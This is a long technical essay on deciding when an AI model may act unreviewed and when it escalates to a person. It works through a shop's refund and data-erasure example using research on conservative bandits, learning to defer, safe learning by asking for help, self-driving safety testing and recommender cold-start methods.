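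A shop that learns each outcome before the next refund can do better by stopping the trial at the first error, because an early error makes it very likely that the assistant has misread the rule. The trial then becomes worthwhile with at least seven foreign gifts instead of 14, since an assistant that has misread the rule usually handles only two or three refunds before the shop stops it, which limits the loss. Stopping at the first error would be too strict after a longer clean record. If the assistant gets 12 refunds right and then one wrong, its expected error rate is still just below 6 percent.

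### Learning without letting errors through

The trials above are expensive because wrong refunds reach customers. In a shadow trial, the system's wrong refunds don't reach them. Each shadow trial costs the same 4.80 dollars as any other escalation, plus the cost of comparing the system's answer with the person's. If the comparison is free, five shadow trials followed by the same promotion rule pay off from the sixth refund. With ten foreign gifts, the shop then gains about 8 dollars on average, whereas it loses 6 dollars with unreviewed trials. If each comparison costs 1 dollar, the shadow trials pay off from the eighth refund.

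The person's own mistakes make the shadow trials slightly less reliable. If the shop counts every disagreement against the assistant, a good assistant will pass five trials about 90 percent of the time instead of 95.

Shadow trials also remove the need to choose a number of trials in advance. A shop that sees the assistant's outcomes even when it escalates doesn't have to accept a loss today in order to learn. It can escalate until letting the assistant act has the lower expected cost. With the manager's prior, this happens after three correct answers, which bring the expected error rate down to 4.8 percent, from 6.1 percent after two. The number of future tasks then matters only for deciding whether the comparison is worth setting up.

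This holds only if the shop keeps seeing outcomes after it promotes the assistant. If it doesn't, it learns nothing more after the promotion, so waiting for a few more shadow trials has some value again.

### A budget for experiments

Some organisations can't run shadow trials because they learn the right answer only after somebody acts. Wu, Shariff and colleagues consider a fictional company that wants to try new website designs without its revenue ever falling more than 10 percent below the usual level. In their model, called a conservative bandit, one option, or arm, is the default and has a known average reward. The learner's total expected reward must always stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then, with α set to 0.1 for the company.

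Their method, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that an upper-confidence-bound rule would choose. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of what the total reward would be after playing that arm, using the lowest average reward consistent with each arm's past outcomes. If this estimate is above the limit, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds to the budget for later experiments. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes the default as a source of budget for exploration.

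With α at 0.1, the method can first try an unknown arm in round 10. The default reward from the first nine rounds is 90 percent of what ten default rounds would earn, so the company can accept earning nothing in round 10.

The shop would have to wait much longer. If its total cost may never be more than 10 percent above the cost of escalating everything, each escalation adds 48 cents to the budget for trials. In the worst case, the assistant gets every foreign gift wrong and costs 80 dollars a task, 75.20 dollars more than escalating, so the first trial has to wait for the 157th foreign gift. If the manager is certain that the error rate is at most 30 percent, the first trial can come at the 40th. An error costs the shop far more than an ordinary task does, so a limit tied to the ordinary cost allows few trials.

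Wu, Shariff and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, Conservative UCB stays within the limit at all times. Staying within it adds regret proportional to 1/α. A simpler method plays the default until the limit leaves enough room for the worst loss a standard bandit algorithm could incur, then switches to that algorithm. Its worst-case regret is higher than the standard algorithm's by a factor of order 1/(αμ), where μ is the default's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.1 and μ at 0.5, 1/(αμ) is 20. The paper also proves that any method that stays within the limit must, in the worst case, incur the same extra regret as Conservative UCB, up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with a default reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an unconstrained rule. An older method that checks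 the limit only at the end had less regret, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

Later papers define the limit differently. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their expected values, and assumes that the default always pays the same amount. The shop's default pays varying amounts, so if a support worker gets the first foreign gift wrong, the shop has spent 84 dollars against an allowance of 5.28 dollars without any experiment.

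*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the default's. This limit is stricter because extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a shortfall. At the shop, the assistant could act only if its error rate were known to be at most 6.6 percent, so it could never try a completely unknown class. It would need evidence from related tasks or shadow trials before its first refund.

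A limit on the total also doesn't prevent one very bad outcome. A shop that has saved enough budget may spend all of it on a single refund, which is acceptable if the loss is 80 dollars but not if the shop couldn't recover from it.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

The "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework from Li and colleagues seems closer to escalation. The learner gets a series of cases and must either answer each one accurately or say "I don't know". After each "I don't know" it observes the outcome, as the shop does after a shadow trial. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner may say "I don't know" must also have a limit, so that it can't avoid every question.

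The limit on how often the learner says "I don't know" depends on what it has to find out. If observations involve no chance and only a finite number of rules are possible, each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the limit is the number of rules minus one. In an example from the paper, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether a group will fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. Without knowing this structure, the owner might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

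Chance makes the task much harder. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads, with an accuracy of ε and a failure probability of δ, the learner may need

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

observations. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. An error rate works like the coin. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the shop would need 738 outcomes. If the observed rate were then 1 percent, this would only just rule out rates above 6 percent. The zero-failure test needs 49 outcomes because it answers an easier question, whether the rate is below one fixed limit, and because it uses the fact that outcomes vary little when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover a coin that lands heads half the time.

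In return, the KWIK guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that depends on the learner's own earlier decisions, so the cases don't have to be a random sample. This is useful in a shop where the assistant's behaviour influences which refunds customers ask for.

The ban on inaccurate answers can be very expensive. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls it "excessively strong", since a learner with n yes-or-no features may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can rule out a mistake. Suppose refunds have ten such features and the assistant fails on exactly one combination of them. A KWIK learner might escalate 1,023 different combinations before it identified that one, which would cost more than 4,000 dollars at the shop's prices. A learner that always predicted success would identify it after a single mistake, at a cost of 80 dollars.

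According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), if the learner sees the right answer in every round, KWIK is the special case of learning with abstention in which a mistake carries an infinite loss and abstaining a finite one. The paper also mentions a relaxed version that permits a fixed number of mistakes. This version fits the shop better because its errors have a finite cost. The strict version suits tasks where preventing an error is worth any number of escalations.

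### The visit count in R-MAX

KWIK generalises an idea from reinforcement learning, where an action earns a reward and also changes the situation, or state, in which the learner acts next. The *R-MAX* algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. It plans on that assumption and updates its model as it observes what happens. Li and colleagues explain that the algorithm separates the "known", which it has estimated accurately, from the "unknown", which needs more experience. It keeps the optimistic assumption about an action in a given state until it has tried that action there often enough, which leads it to explore where it has the least experience.

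The number of visits depends on the accuracy the user wants. For a single probability, Hoeffding's inequality again gives 738 visits for an accuracy of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If the learner has to get 20 such probabilities right at once, each can have only one twentieth of the 5 percent risk of error, and the count rises to 1,337. Real applications usually involve more than 20 probabilities. These visits let the algorithm reach a near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, rather than exponentially.

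This count is an observation threshold much like the shop's, but R-MAX steers the learner toward unfamiliar states to reach it, whereas the shop leaves an unfamiliar class to people until it has enough outcomes. Li and colleagues recommend R-MAX's approach for bandits, choosing the better arm if both are known and an unknown arm otherwise. A shop can use the count without R-MAX's optimism about unfamiliar states by collecting the outcomes in shadow trials.

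### Online learning to defer

Most research on learning to defer trains the system once, on data that include every expert's answer. In two 2026 papers, the system learns while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that either labels each case itself or passes it to one of the experts available at the time. The only feedback it receives is whether the chosen answer was right and, if it passed the case on, what the expert cost.

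The system sometimes chooses at random so that it keeps learning about options it doesn't currently prefer. In the main theorem, the probability of a random choice is one half at first, 10 percent by round 1,000 and 1 percent by round 1,000,000. If, roughly, one linear scoring rule is right for all rounds, the expected regret grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds to the power of two thirds. With eight times as many rounds, this limit is about four times as high, so the limit on average regret per round halves. If one option is almost always clearly the best, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Dang and colleagues don't claim that their test data meet this condition.

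One test used 100,000 news reports on four topics and three artificial experts, each reliable on two topics and guessing on the other two. Although the experts' availability and strengths changed over time, the system mostly sent cases to experts who got them right, and its accuracy rose. The test included no human experts and used a different learning procedure from the one in the proofs.

The system's random choices include every possible label as well as the experts, so it sometimes gives an answer that it estimates to be wrong. A misfiled news report does little harm, but a refund assistant that worked this way would sometimes, by design, pay an arbitrary person. The shop would have to limit the random choice to the assistant's best answer or escalation.

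*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores by asking experts, the reverse of the usual direction. The system makes numerical forecasts and can pay for an expert's forecast, which it corrects for known biases before using. It sees the true outcome in every round, so it always learns how good its own forecast was, but it learns about an expert only by asking. The method therefore estimates how much asking would save after the fee, and adds a bonus if it is unsure about the expert. Because of this bonus, a system with little history asks more often than its estimates alone would justify.

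This is also the right direction for a shop with a recent hire whose error rate nobody knows. The same reasoning applies to the model of Saketos and colleagues, in which the system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers. Exploration should favour the option that produces outcomes the shop wouldn't otherwise see. The shop should let the assistant act if only unreviewed refunds produce outcomes, and escalate somewhat more often than the break-even rate implies if only a person's check does. A shop that copies an optimistic bandit rule without checking which option produces outcomes may experiment on its customers without learning anything.

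Montreuil and colleagues prove that their method's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds times a logarithm, provided that simple linear models describe both the best corrections and the expected losses. They compared the method with seven bandit algorithms that use expert answers unchanged, on one synthetic data set and three based on weather records. On all four, its cost was 2 to 7 percent lower than that of the best alternative. Much of this improvement seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing better when to ask, since a simpler bandit rule with the same corrections did equally well on three of the four data sets. As the fee rose 50-fold on one data set, the share of rounds in which the system asked fell from 96 to 0.1 percent. The experts were other forecasting models or simulated sensors, so the results don't show how well the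 method would work with people.

### Are bandits the wrong model?

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues argue in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) that bandits fit deferral poorly. They want to train a router, the part of a system that decides which expert gets each case, while requesting as few expert answers as possible. A bandit algorithm is designed to perform well while it learns. It can do so by sending every case of a certain kind to one good expert, but then it never collects the varied data needed to make the final router accurate.

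They also object that a standard bandit must choose an arm in every round and so requests an answer each time. Adding an arm for not asking would require a reward that includes the value of the information the learner gave up, which nobody observes. Rewarding accurate answers doesn't solve this, because the most useful question may be one that an expert gets wrong. Their method asks for an expert's answer only where the routers still under consideration disagree. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the expert queries.

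The objection is convincing for the problem they study, where the right labels are known in advance and no customer is waiting. At the shop, however, every trial without review affects a real refund. The shop wants to keep losses low during the learning period, so total cost is a sensible goal. DeSalvo and colleagues note that Reid and colleagues had already modelled deferral to a single expert as a two-armed bandit with a budget, but they consider that model's assumptions about performance too restrictive.

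Their point about information does apply to the shop. A rule that scores each refund only by its immediate cost will escalate the first foreign gift and every one after it. The calculation with 14 refunds avoids this by counting later savings, but it needs a prior and a forecast of volume. Without either, the shop is better off running a few shadow trials than relying on an optimistic algorithm.

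## Asking for help when an error cannot be undone

Bandit methods let the shop's assistant learn by making mistakes, which the shop can afford when a mistake costs 80 dollars. Suppose customers also ask the shop to erase their personal data. For each request, somebody has to write a command that deletes records from the shop's only database, which has no backup. If a command deletes too little, the shop can run another. If a command matches too many records and deletes every order, the shop has to close.

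If 0.5 percent of the assistant's commands did this, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 erasures would be

1 − 0.995^1,000 = 99.3 percent

The shop would probably be gone by the 139th task. The same error rate would be excellent for refunds. The assistant would make about five mistakes in 1,000 tasks, costing 400 dollars, while escalating all 1,000 would cost 4,800 dollars.

To have a 95 percent chance of completing 1,000 erasures without an error, the assistant must have an error rate no higher than about 1 in 19,500. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 58,404 error-free trials under the zero-failure formula. The ratio is about the same at any scale, so the shop needs about 58 error-free trials for every task it later wants the assistant to handle alone, and few task classes will ever have that many.

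### Why low regret is no protection

The usual guarantee for a bandit method is that regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks. With square-root growth, for example, a learner might make 100 errors in its first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 in its first million. Its average error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, which satisfies the guarantee, but it may have made every kind of error a few times along the way. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that such guarantees allow any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average loss per task goes to zero. A shop that permanently loses its database to one of these mistakes never gets to the later tasks that would bring the average down.

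In each round of their model, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor's action takes effect and the agent sees it. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the model multiplies payoffs across rounds instead of adding them. Three erasures with payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.98 therefore leave a 97 percent chance that the database survives.

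Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus the agent's. As the number of rounds grows, both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must approach zero. An agent that always asked would have no regret, but the mentor would be doing all the work.

The agent never observes the payoffs. After an erasure, the shop knows whether the database survived, but not whether the risk was 0 or 2 percent. A clean record therefore doesn't count in the agent's favor, although it would in the 49-outcome test. The agent learns only from what the mentor does.

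### When asking is enough

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means an action the mentor took in a similar case is almost as safe as the action the mentor would take in the current case. The difference in risk is at most a constant K times the distance between the two cases.

Even with this assumption, the task is provably impossible in general. If the share of time steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, meaning that catastrophe becomes nearly certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

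The proof places the inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. A query in one section reveals nothing about the rest, so the agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Suppose there are a million tasks, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and K is 1. At least 9,000 sections contain no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Each adds a risk of only 0.0025 percent on average, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

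The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. Both measure how freely a class of rules can produce different patterns of answers. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs also can't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. Rules with one cutoff on a continuous scale, such as "approve if the package weighs less than x", have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they need this condition on the inputs.

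Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero under these conditions. An agent that can learn the mentor's policy when mistakes are harmless can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic, as long as it may ask for help.

### Distance instead of a count

The algorithm has two parts. The first weights each candidate policy and uses the weights to choose which one proposes an action. It occasionally queries the mentor, at random times, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor. This limits how often the proposal differs from what the mentor would do.

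The second part checks whether the case is familiar by finding the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is too far away, the agent asks for help. This limits the harm of a wrong proposal. If the agent departs from the mentor 40 times and each departure adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total added risk is at most 4 percentage points.

Suppose the assistant proposes to delete a customer's address but keep the invoices. It can go ahead if a person once did the same for a very similar account, but 10,000 dissimilar cases would not be enough. An observation threshold would block the assistant after the one similar case and allow it to proceed after the 10,000 dissimilar ones, because it counts every case in the class equally.

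The permitted distance depends on how many tasks the agent is expected to handle. A small risk per task adds up, so a shop that plans for a million erasures has to set a stricter limit than one that plans for a thousand.

### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

In this model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each action change the situation the agent faces next. Nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

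Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. Some definitions of regret judge an agent only on the situations it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does as well as possible, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent, so an agent in Hell falls further behind the mentor at every step.

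They build on the earlier result to prove that the query rate and the average loss compared with the mentor can both go to zero in this setting too. Over T steps, the total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in the catastrophe model, where regret is measured as a sum. If that regret shrinks toward zero, so does the average loss per step. An algorithm with this guarantee in every such environment must reach much the same situations as the mentor, so it earns almost as much reward.

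The weakness is that the agent may ask many questions. If m features describe each case, the upper bound on the share of tasks that go to the mentor shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2m + 2)). The table shows this factor without the constants that multiply it, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't predict how often an agent would ask.

| Features describing a case | 10,000 tasks | 1,000,000 tasks |
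|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% |

The limit on the added risk of catastrophe is the same factor, apart from a logarithm and other constants. With 100 features, both limits would be too loose to be useful for any number of erasures the shop will ever handle. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a stock of past cases so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of case.

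### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of models of how the world might respond to its actions. Each model has a probability, which the agent updates as it observes what happens. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those models. This method does not need a measure of distance.

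Suppose the assistant is considering a new delete command. It gives a 90 percent probability to a model in which the command removes only the named customer, 8 percent to one in which it also removes that customer's invoices, and 2 percent to one in which it wipes the database. If β is 95 percent, the assistant considers only the first two models, because their combined probability is 98 percent. If β is 99 percent, it must also consider the third, so the worst case is that the command wipes the database and the shop has to close.

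To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over if the worst-case value is zero, meaning every plan ends in zero reward under at least one of the models.

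Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, but the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't favour either model over the other. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

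The required β can be very high. The probability that the protection fails is at most 1 − β divided by the twin's initial probability. If the twin starts at 0.1 percent and the shop wants to limit that probability to 5 percent, β must be at least 99.995 percent.

The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. The first refund of a foreign gift is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic assistant would probably leave it to a person. After a person has made one such refund, the theorem no longer applies to refunding foreign gifts, but it can still apply to wiping the database.

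Over time, the agent's results become at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

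### What the theorems assume

Both approaches measure the agent against the mentor, so neither guarantees that the agent will be safer than the mentor. If the shop's engineer wiped the database once in 1,000 erasures on average, the shop would have a 63 percent chance of closing within 1,000 erasures, and an assistant that did almost as well as the engineer would not lower that risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

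The theorems also assume that the mentor responds at once. The shop doesn't need this for erasures, because the data can stay in the database a day longer if the engineer is busy. But a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 130 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. A system that asks for help needs something safe to do until the answer comes, and a car on a motorway may not have a safe option.

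In these models, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who only supervises may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never take themselves. An engineer who would never write a command that wipes the database might still approve one if the fault is subtle. Having a person do irreversible tasks is therefore safer than letting the AI try them under review.

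The assumption that similar cases carry similar risks is harder to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, that look almost the same. The assumption could fail if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm. They answer that a better description of the spots would place the two far apart. That is true, but whoever designs the description has to know where the risk jumps.

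At the shop, "delete all orders marked as tests" and "delete all orders not marked as tests" differ by one word, but the second would ruin the business. A distance based on wording would place them close together. The shop could instead count the records each command affects and send any command that touches more than one customer to the engineer. This would guard against a danger the staff already know about, but for unknown dangers the theory requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues describe building one as a major open problem.

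Cohen and Hutter's agent instead needs its set of models to include the true model of the world. A set large enough to make this a safe assumption is far too large to compute with.

### A threshold of 275 million miles

A self-driving car often has no time to ask a person, so its developers have to show that it is safe without help. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much test driving this would take. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. This is the same test as the shop's 49-outcome test, with miles in place of refunds. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years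 to cover that distance.

A fleet that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would still have only a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that a fleet whose death rate is really 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is safer. That would take the 100 cars about 500 years. If the rate is only 5 percent lower, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

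The death rate for human drivers may also change during the test. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicles.

A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But somebody would have to permit that many cars on public roads before the evidence existed.

Less serious events are much easier to test for. Two months without an injury could be enough to show that the same 100 cars have an injury rate no higher than the reported rate for human drivers. One month without a crash could be enough to show the same for their crash rate. Whether a low crash rate also means a low death rate again depends on similarity, this time between minor crashes and fatal ones. A car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

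### The cost of never promoting

One response is to leave some kinds of tasks to people permanently. However serious an error would be, this reduces the risk only if people do those tasks more safely than the system would.

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 erasures a year and its engineer wipes the database in one of every 10,000 erasures on average, which gives the shop a 9.5 percent chance of closing each year. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 100,000, using it would cut that chance to 1 percent. But the shop would need about 30,000 clean outcomes, or 30 years of erasures, to show that the assistant is even as safe as the engineer. Keeping the engineer is sensible because nobody knows the assistant's rate, but if the assistant is safer, the shop runs a higher risk of closing every year.

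Waiting could do much more harm on the roads. About 32,700 people died in American traffic in 2013. If self-driving cars had driven every mile that year, about 6,500 fewer people would have died at a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, and about 6,500 more at a rate 20 percent above it. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* describes a later RAND report on the lives that earlier introduction could save over time. Any such estimate depends on how safe the cars are or will become, which test driving can't establish in advance.

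A road death is irreversible, but a country setting traffic policy can add up the losses, as with refunds, and compare the expected deaths under each policy. It can also start small. At the human death rate, the 100-car fleet would cause about one death every four years while it collected evidence about crashes and injuries. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilot studies, along with regulations that change as the evidence comes in. The shop can't start small with erasures because it would not survive its first serious error.

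The shop can, however, make the error reversible. Suppose a backup reduces the cost of a wiped database to 2,000 dollars, and an escalation still costs 4 dollars. The break-even rate becomes 0.21 percent, and the zero-failure formula requires 1,426 clean outcomes, which the shop could collect in under a year and a half. It should first practise restoring the database, because a backup that fails one time in ten still leaves a tenth of the original risk.

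## Borrowing evidence from similar tasks: recommender methods

The minimum counts so far treat each task class separately, so a new class such as foreign gifts always starts with no evidence, even though the shop's assistant may have handled thousands of similar tasks. People who build recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or news articles, are familiar with this problem because they constantly have to judge new items from what they know about old ones.

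### Films that nobody has rated

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. This fails if the film has no ratings. Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, define the cold-start problem as recommending items that nobody in the data has rated. They note that the term can also refer to new users, whose tastes the system doesn't know.

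To address this, the researchers use features of the item, in this case a film's cast. The method learns hidden groups that link people to the actors they tend to watch, then places a new film among those groups according to its actors. The researchers hid 331 of 1,682 films and tried to predict which of 943 people had rated them. Using the cast helped only a little. When every person had to get the same number of recommendations, the method scored 0.64, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 0.98 for a perfect recommender.

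When the system could recommend more films to some people than to others, the method scored 0.743. A trivial rule that recommended everything to the most active users first scored 0.747. Schein and colleagues conclude that anyone testing a sophisticated method should compare it with simple rules like this one. For the shop, the simple rule is to assume that the assistant is wrong as often on a new class as on its other classes.

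Another common fallback is popularity. A recommender that knows nothing about a new user can suggest whatever most people like. This doesn't help with a new film, which has had no chance to become popular.

The shop could use features too. Suppose the assistant gets 2 percent of ordinary refunds wrong, 1 percent of refunds for gifts bought in the local currency, and 4 percent of foreign refunds that go back to the buyer. If the two effects add up, a gift subtracts 1 point and a foreign currency adds 2, so the predicted error rate for foreign gifts is 3 percent. But for a foreign gift, the assistant must also decide whether to pay in the buyer's currency or the recipient's. It doesn't face that decision with the other refunds, so no amount of evidence about the separate features will show how it decides.

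### Weighted averages and the number 50

A film with three ratings, all of them five stars, shouldn't rank above a film with 300 ratings and an average of 4.5. Recommenders often deal with this by pulling each film's average toward the average of all films:

(n × the film's average + k × the overall average)/(n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings the film has and k is a constant. If the overall average is 3.5 and k is 25, the first film gets 3.66 and the second gets 4.42.

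A principled way to choose k is to divide the variance of individual ratings around a film's true average by the variance of those averages between films. If the two standard deviations are 1 star and half a star, k is 4, and a k of 25 would pull the estimates too far. In practice, builders often try several values and keep the one that best predicts ratings they held back.

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002) chose a similar constant by trial in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, which extends their 1999 conference paper with Borchers, *An Algorithmic Framework for Performing Collaborative Filtering*. Their recommender predicts a person's ratings from "neighbours", people whose past ratings correlate with that person's. They had noticed that neighbours who shared only three to five rated films with someone often had very high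 correlations with that person but were terrible predictors. They therefore multiplied the correlation by n/50 when two people had rated fewer than 50 films in common, where n is the number of shared films. A correlation of 0.9 based on 10 shared films falls to 0.18, while one of 0.5 based on 40 falls only to 0.40.

The researchers tested several cutoffs on 100,000 film ratings. A cutoff of 10 made predictions worse than no discount at all, which surprised them. Cutoffs of 25 or more improved predictions, and raising the cutoff above 50 had little further effect. So 50 worked on one set of film ratings, where several other values would have worked about as well.

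### Test data without the cold cases

The researchers had removed from that data set everyone who had rated fewer than 20 films. Schein and colleagues also used data with a minimum of 20 ratings per person, and for one test they kept only people with 40 or more. The cutoff of 50 therefore comes from data that excludes the people with the fewest ratings.

Removing users and items with few interactions is still common practice. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, describes k-core filtering as by far the most widely adopted way to do this. It removes users and items with fewer than a set number of interactions. Each removal can push others below the minimum, so the process repeats until everything left meets it. The usual reason for filtering is that a few interactions are too little evidence to learn from.

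Requiring a minimum number of interactions can exclude almost all users. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026), a study of an online marketplace in Bangladesh, requires 10 interactions per user and 3 per item in its main test. This keeps 32.8 percent of the interactions but only 4.2 percent of the users, which the paper acknowledges limits how far its results generalise.

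Winter's bachelor's thesis, *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), measured how excluding less active users affects test results. She ran eleven algorithms on five data sets, with minimums of up to 100 interactions per user. Traditional algorithms scored higher when both the training and the test data excluded less active users, but most of that advantage disappeared when she tested on all users. Winter also cites a review by Beel and Brunel, in which 65 percent of the papers that tested on stored data had filtered it this way.

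A shop makes the same mistake if it judges its assistant only on classes with at least 50 outcomes. Suppose those classes make up 95 percent of tasks, and the assistant gets 2 percent of those tasks wrong and 15 percent of the rest. The report to the manager will show an error rate of 2 percent. The true rate is 2.65 percent, which doesn't sound much worse, but 28 percent of all errors come from the 5 percent of tasks the report omits.

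### New articles on a front page

News sites always face a cold start because their articles go out of date within days. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats choosing an article for Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit, a bandit problem where the learner sees some features before each choice. Its algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the chance of a click from features of the reader and the article, using a separate linear formula for each article. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and shows the article with the highest total.

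A new article starts with every coefficient at zero, so its estimated click rate is zero, but its bonus is large and the algorithm soon shows it to someone. Because the formula uses features, a click from one reader also raises the estimate for similar readers. A second version uses some coefficients specific to each article and some shared by all articles, so estimates for a new article can draw on data from older ones. On recorded traffic with more than 33 million events, the new algorithm got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit without features, and the advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

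LinUCB needs no minimum count, because a failed try costs the site so little.

### Why recommender thresholds don't carry over

A bad film suggestion usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time. A recommender with too little data can also fall back on popular films automatically, which costs nothing. That makes c zero in the break-even rule, so the recommender should use whichever option is wrong less often, however much an error costs. By contrast, the shop's fallback is a person who costs 4 dollars a task, and each of the shop's errors costs 80 dollars.

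It is a coincidence that Herlocker and colleagues' 50 shared ratings are so close to the shop's 49 clean outcomes. The 49 comes from the cost of an error, the cost of asking and the risk the shop accepts, while the 50 minimises the average error over all predicted ratings and depends on none of these. Herlocker and colleagues also assume that a recommender should make a prediction for nearly every item, which rules out leaving the hard ones to somebody else.

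The weighted average is more useful to the shop than any of these cutoffs, because the shop can calculate the constant from its own records.

### A prior from related classes

Suppose the assistant has handled thousands of tasks in each of eight classes related to foreign gifts, with error rates of 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 7 and 12 percent. The manager has no reason to think foreign gifts are easier or harder than a typical class in this group. A reasonable prior for the error rate on foreign gifts is then a distribution with the same average and spread as the eight rates.

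Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it has two levels. Each class has its own error rate, and all of those rates come from one common distribution. If that distribution is a beta distribution with mean m and variance v, the number of outcomes the prior is worth is

k = m(1 − m)/v − 1

As with the films, k is the variance of individual outcomes within a class divided by the variance between classes. The eight rates have a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points, so k is about 25. The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of one error in 25 foreign gifts.

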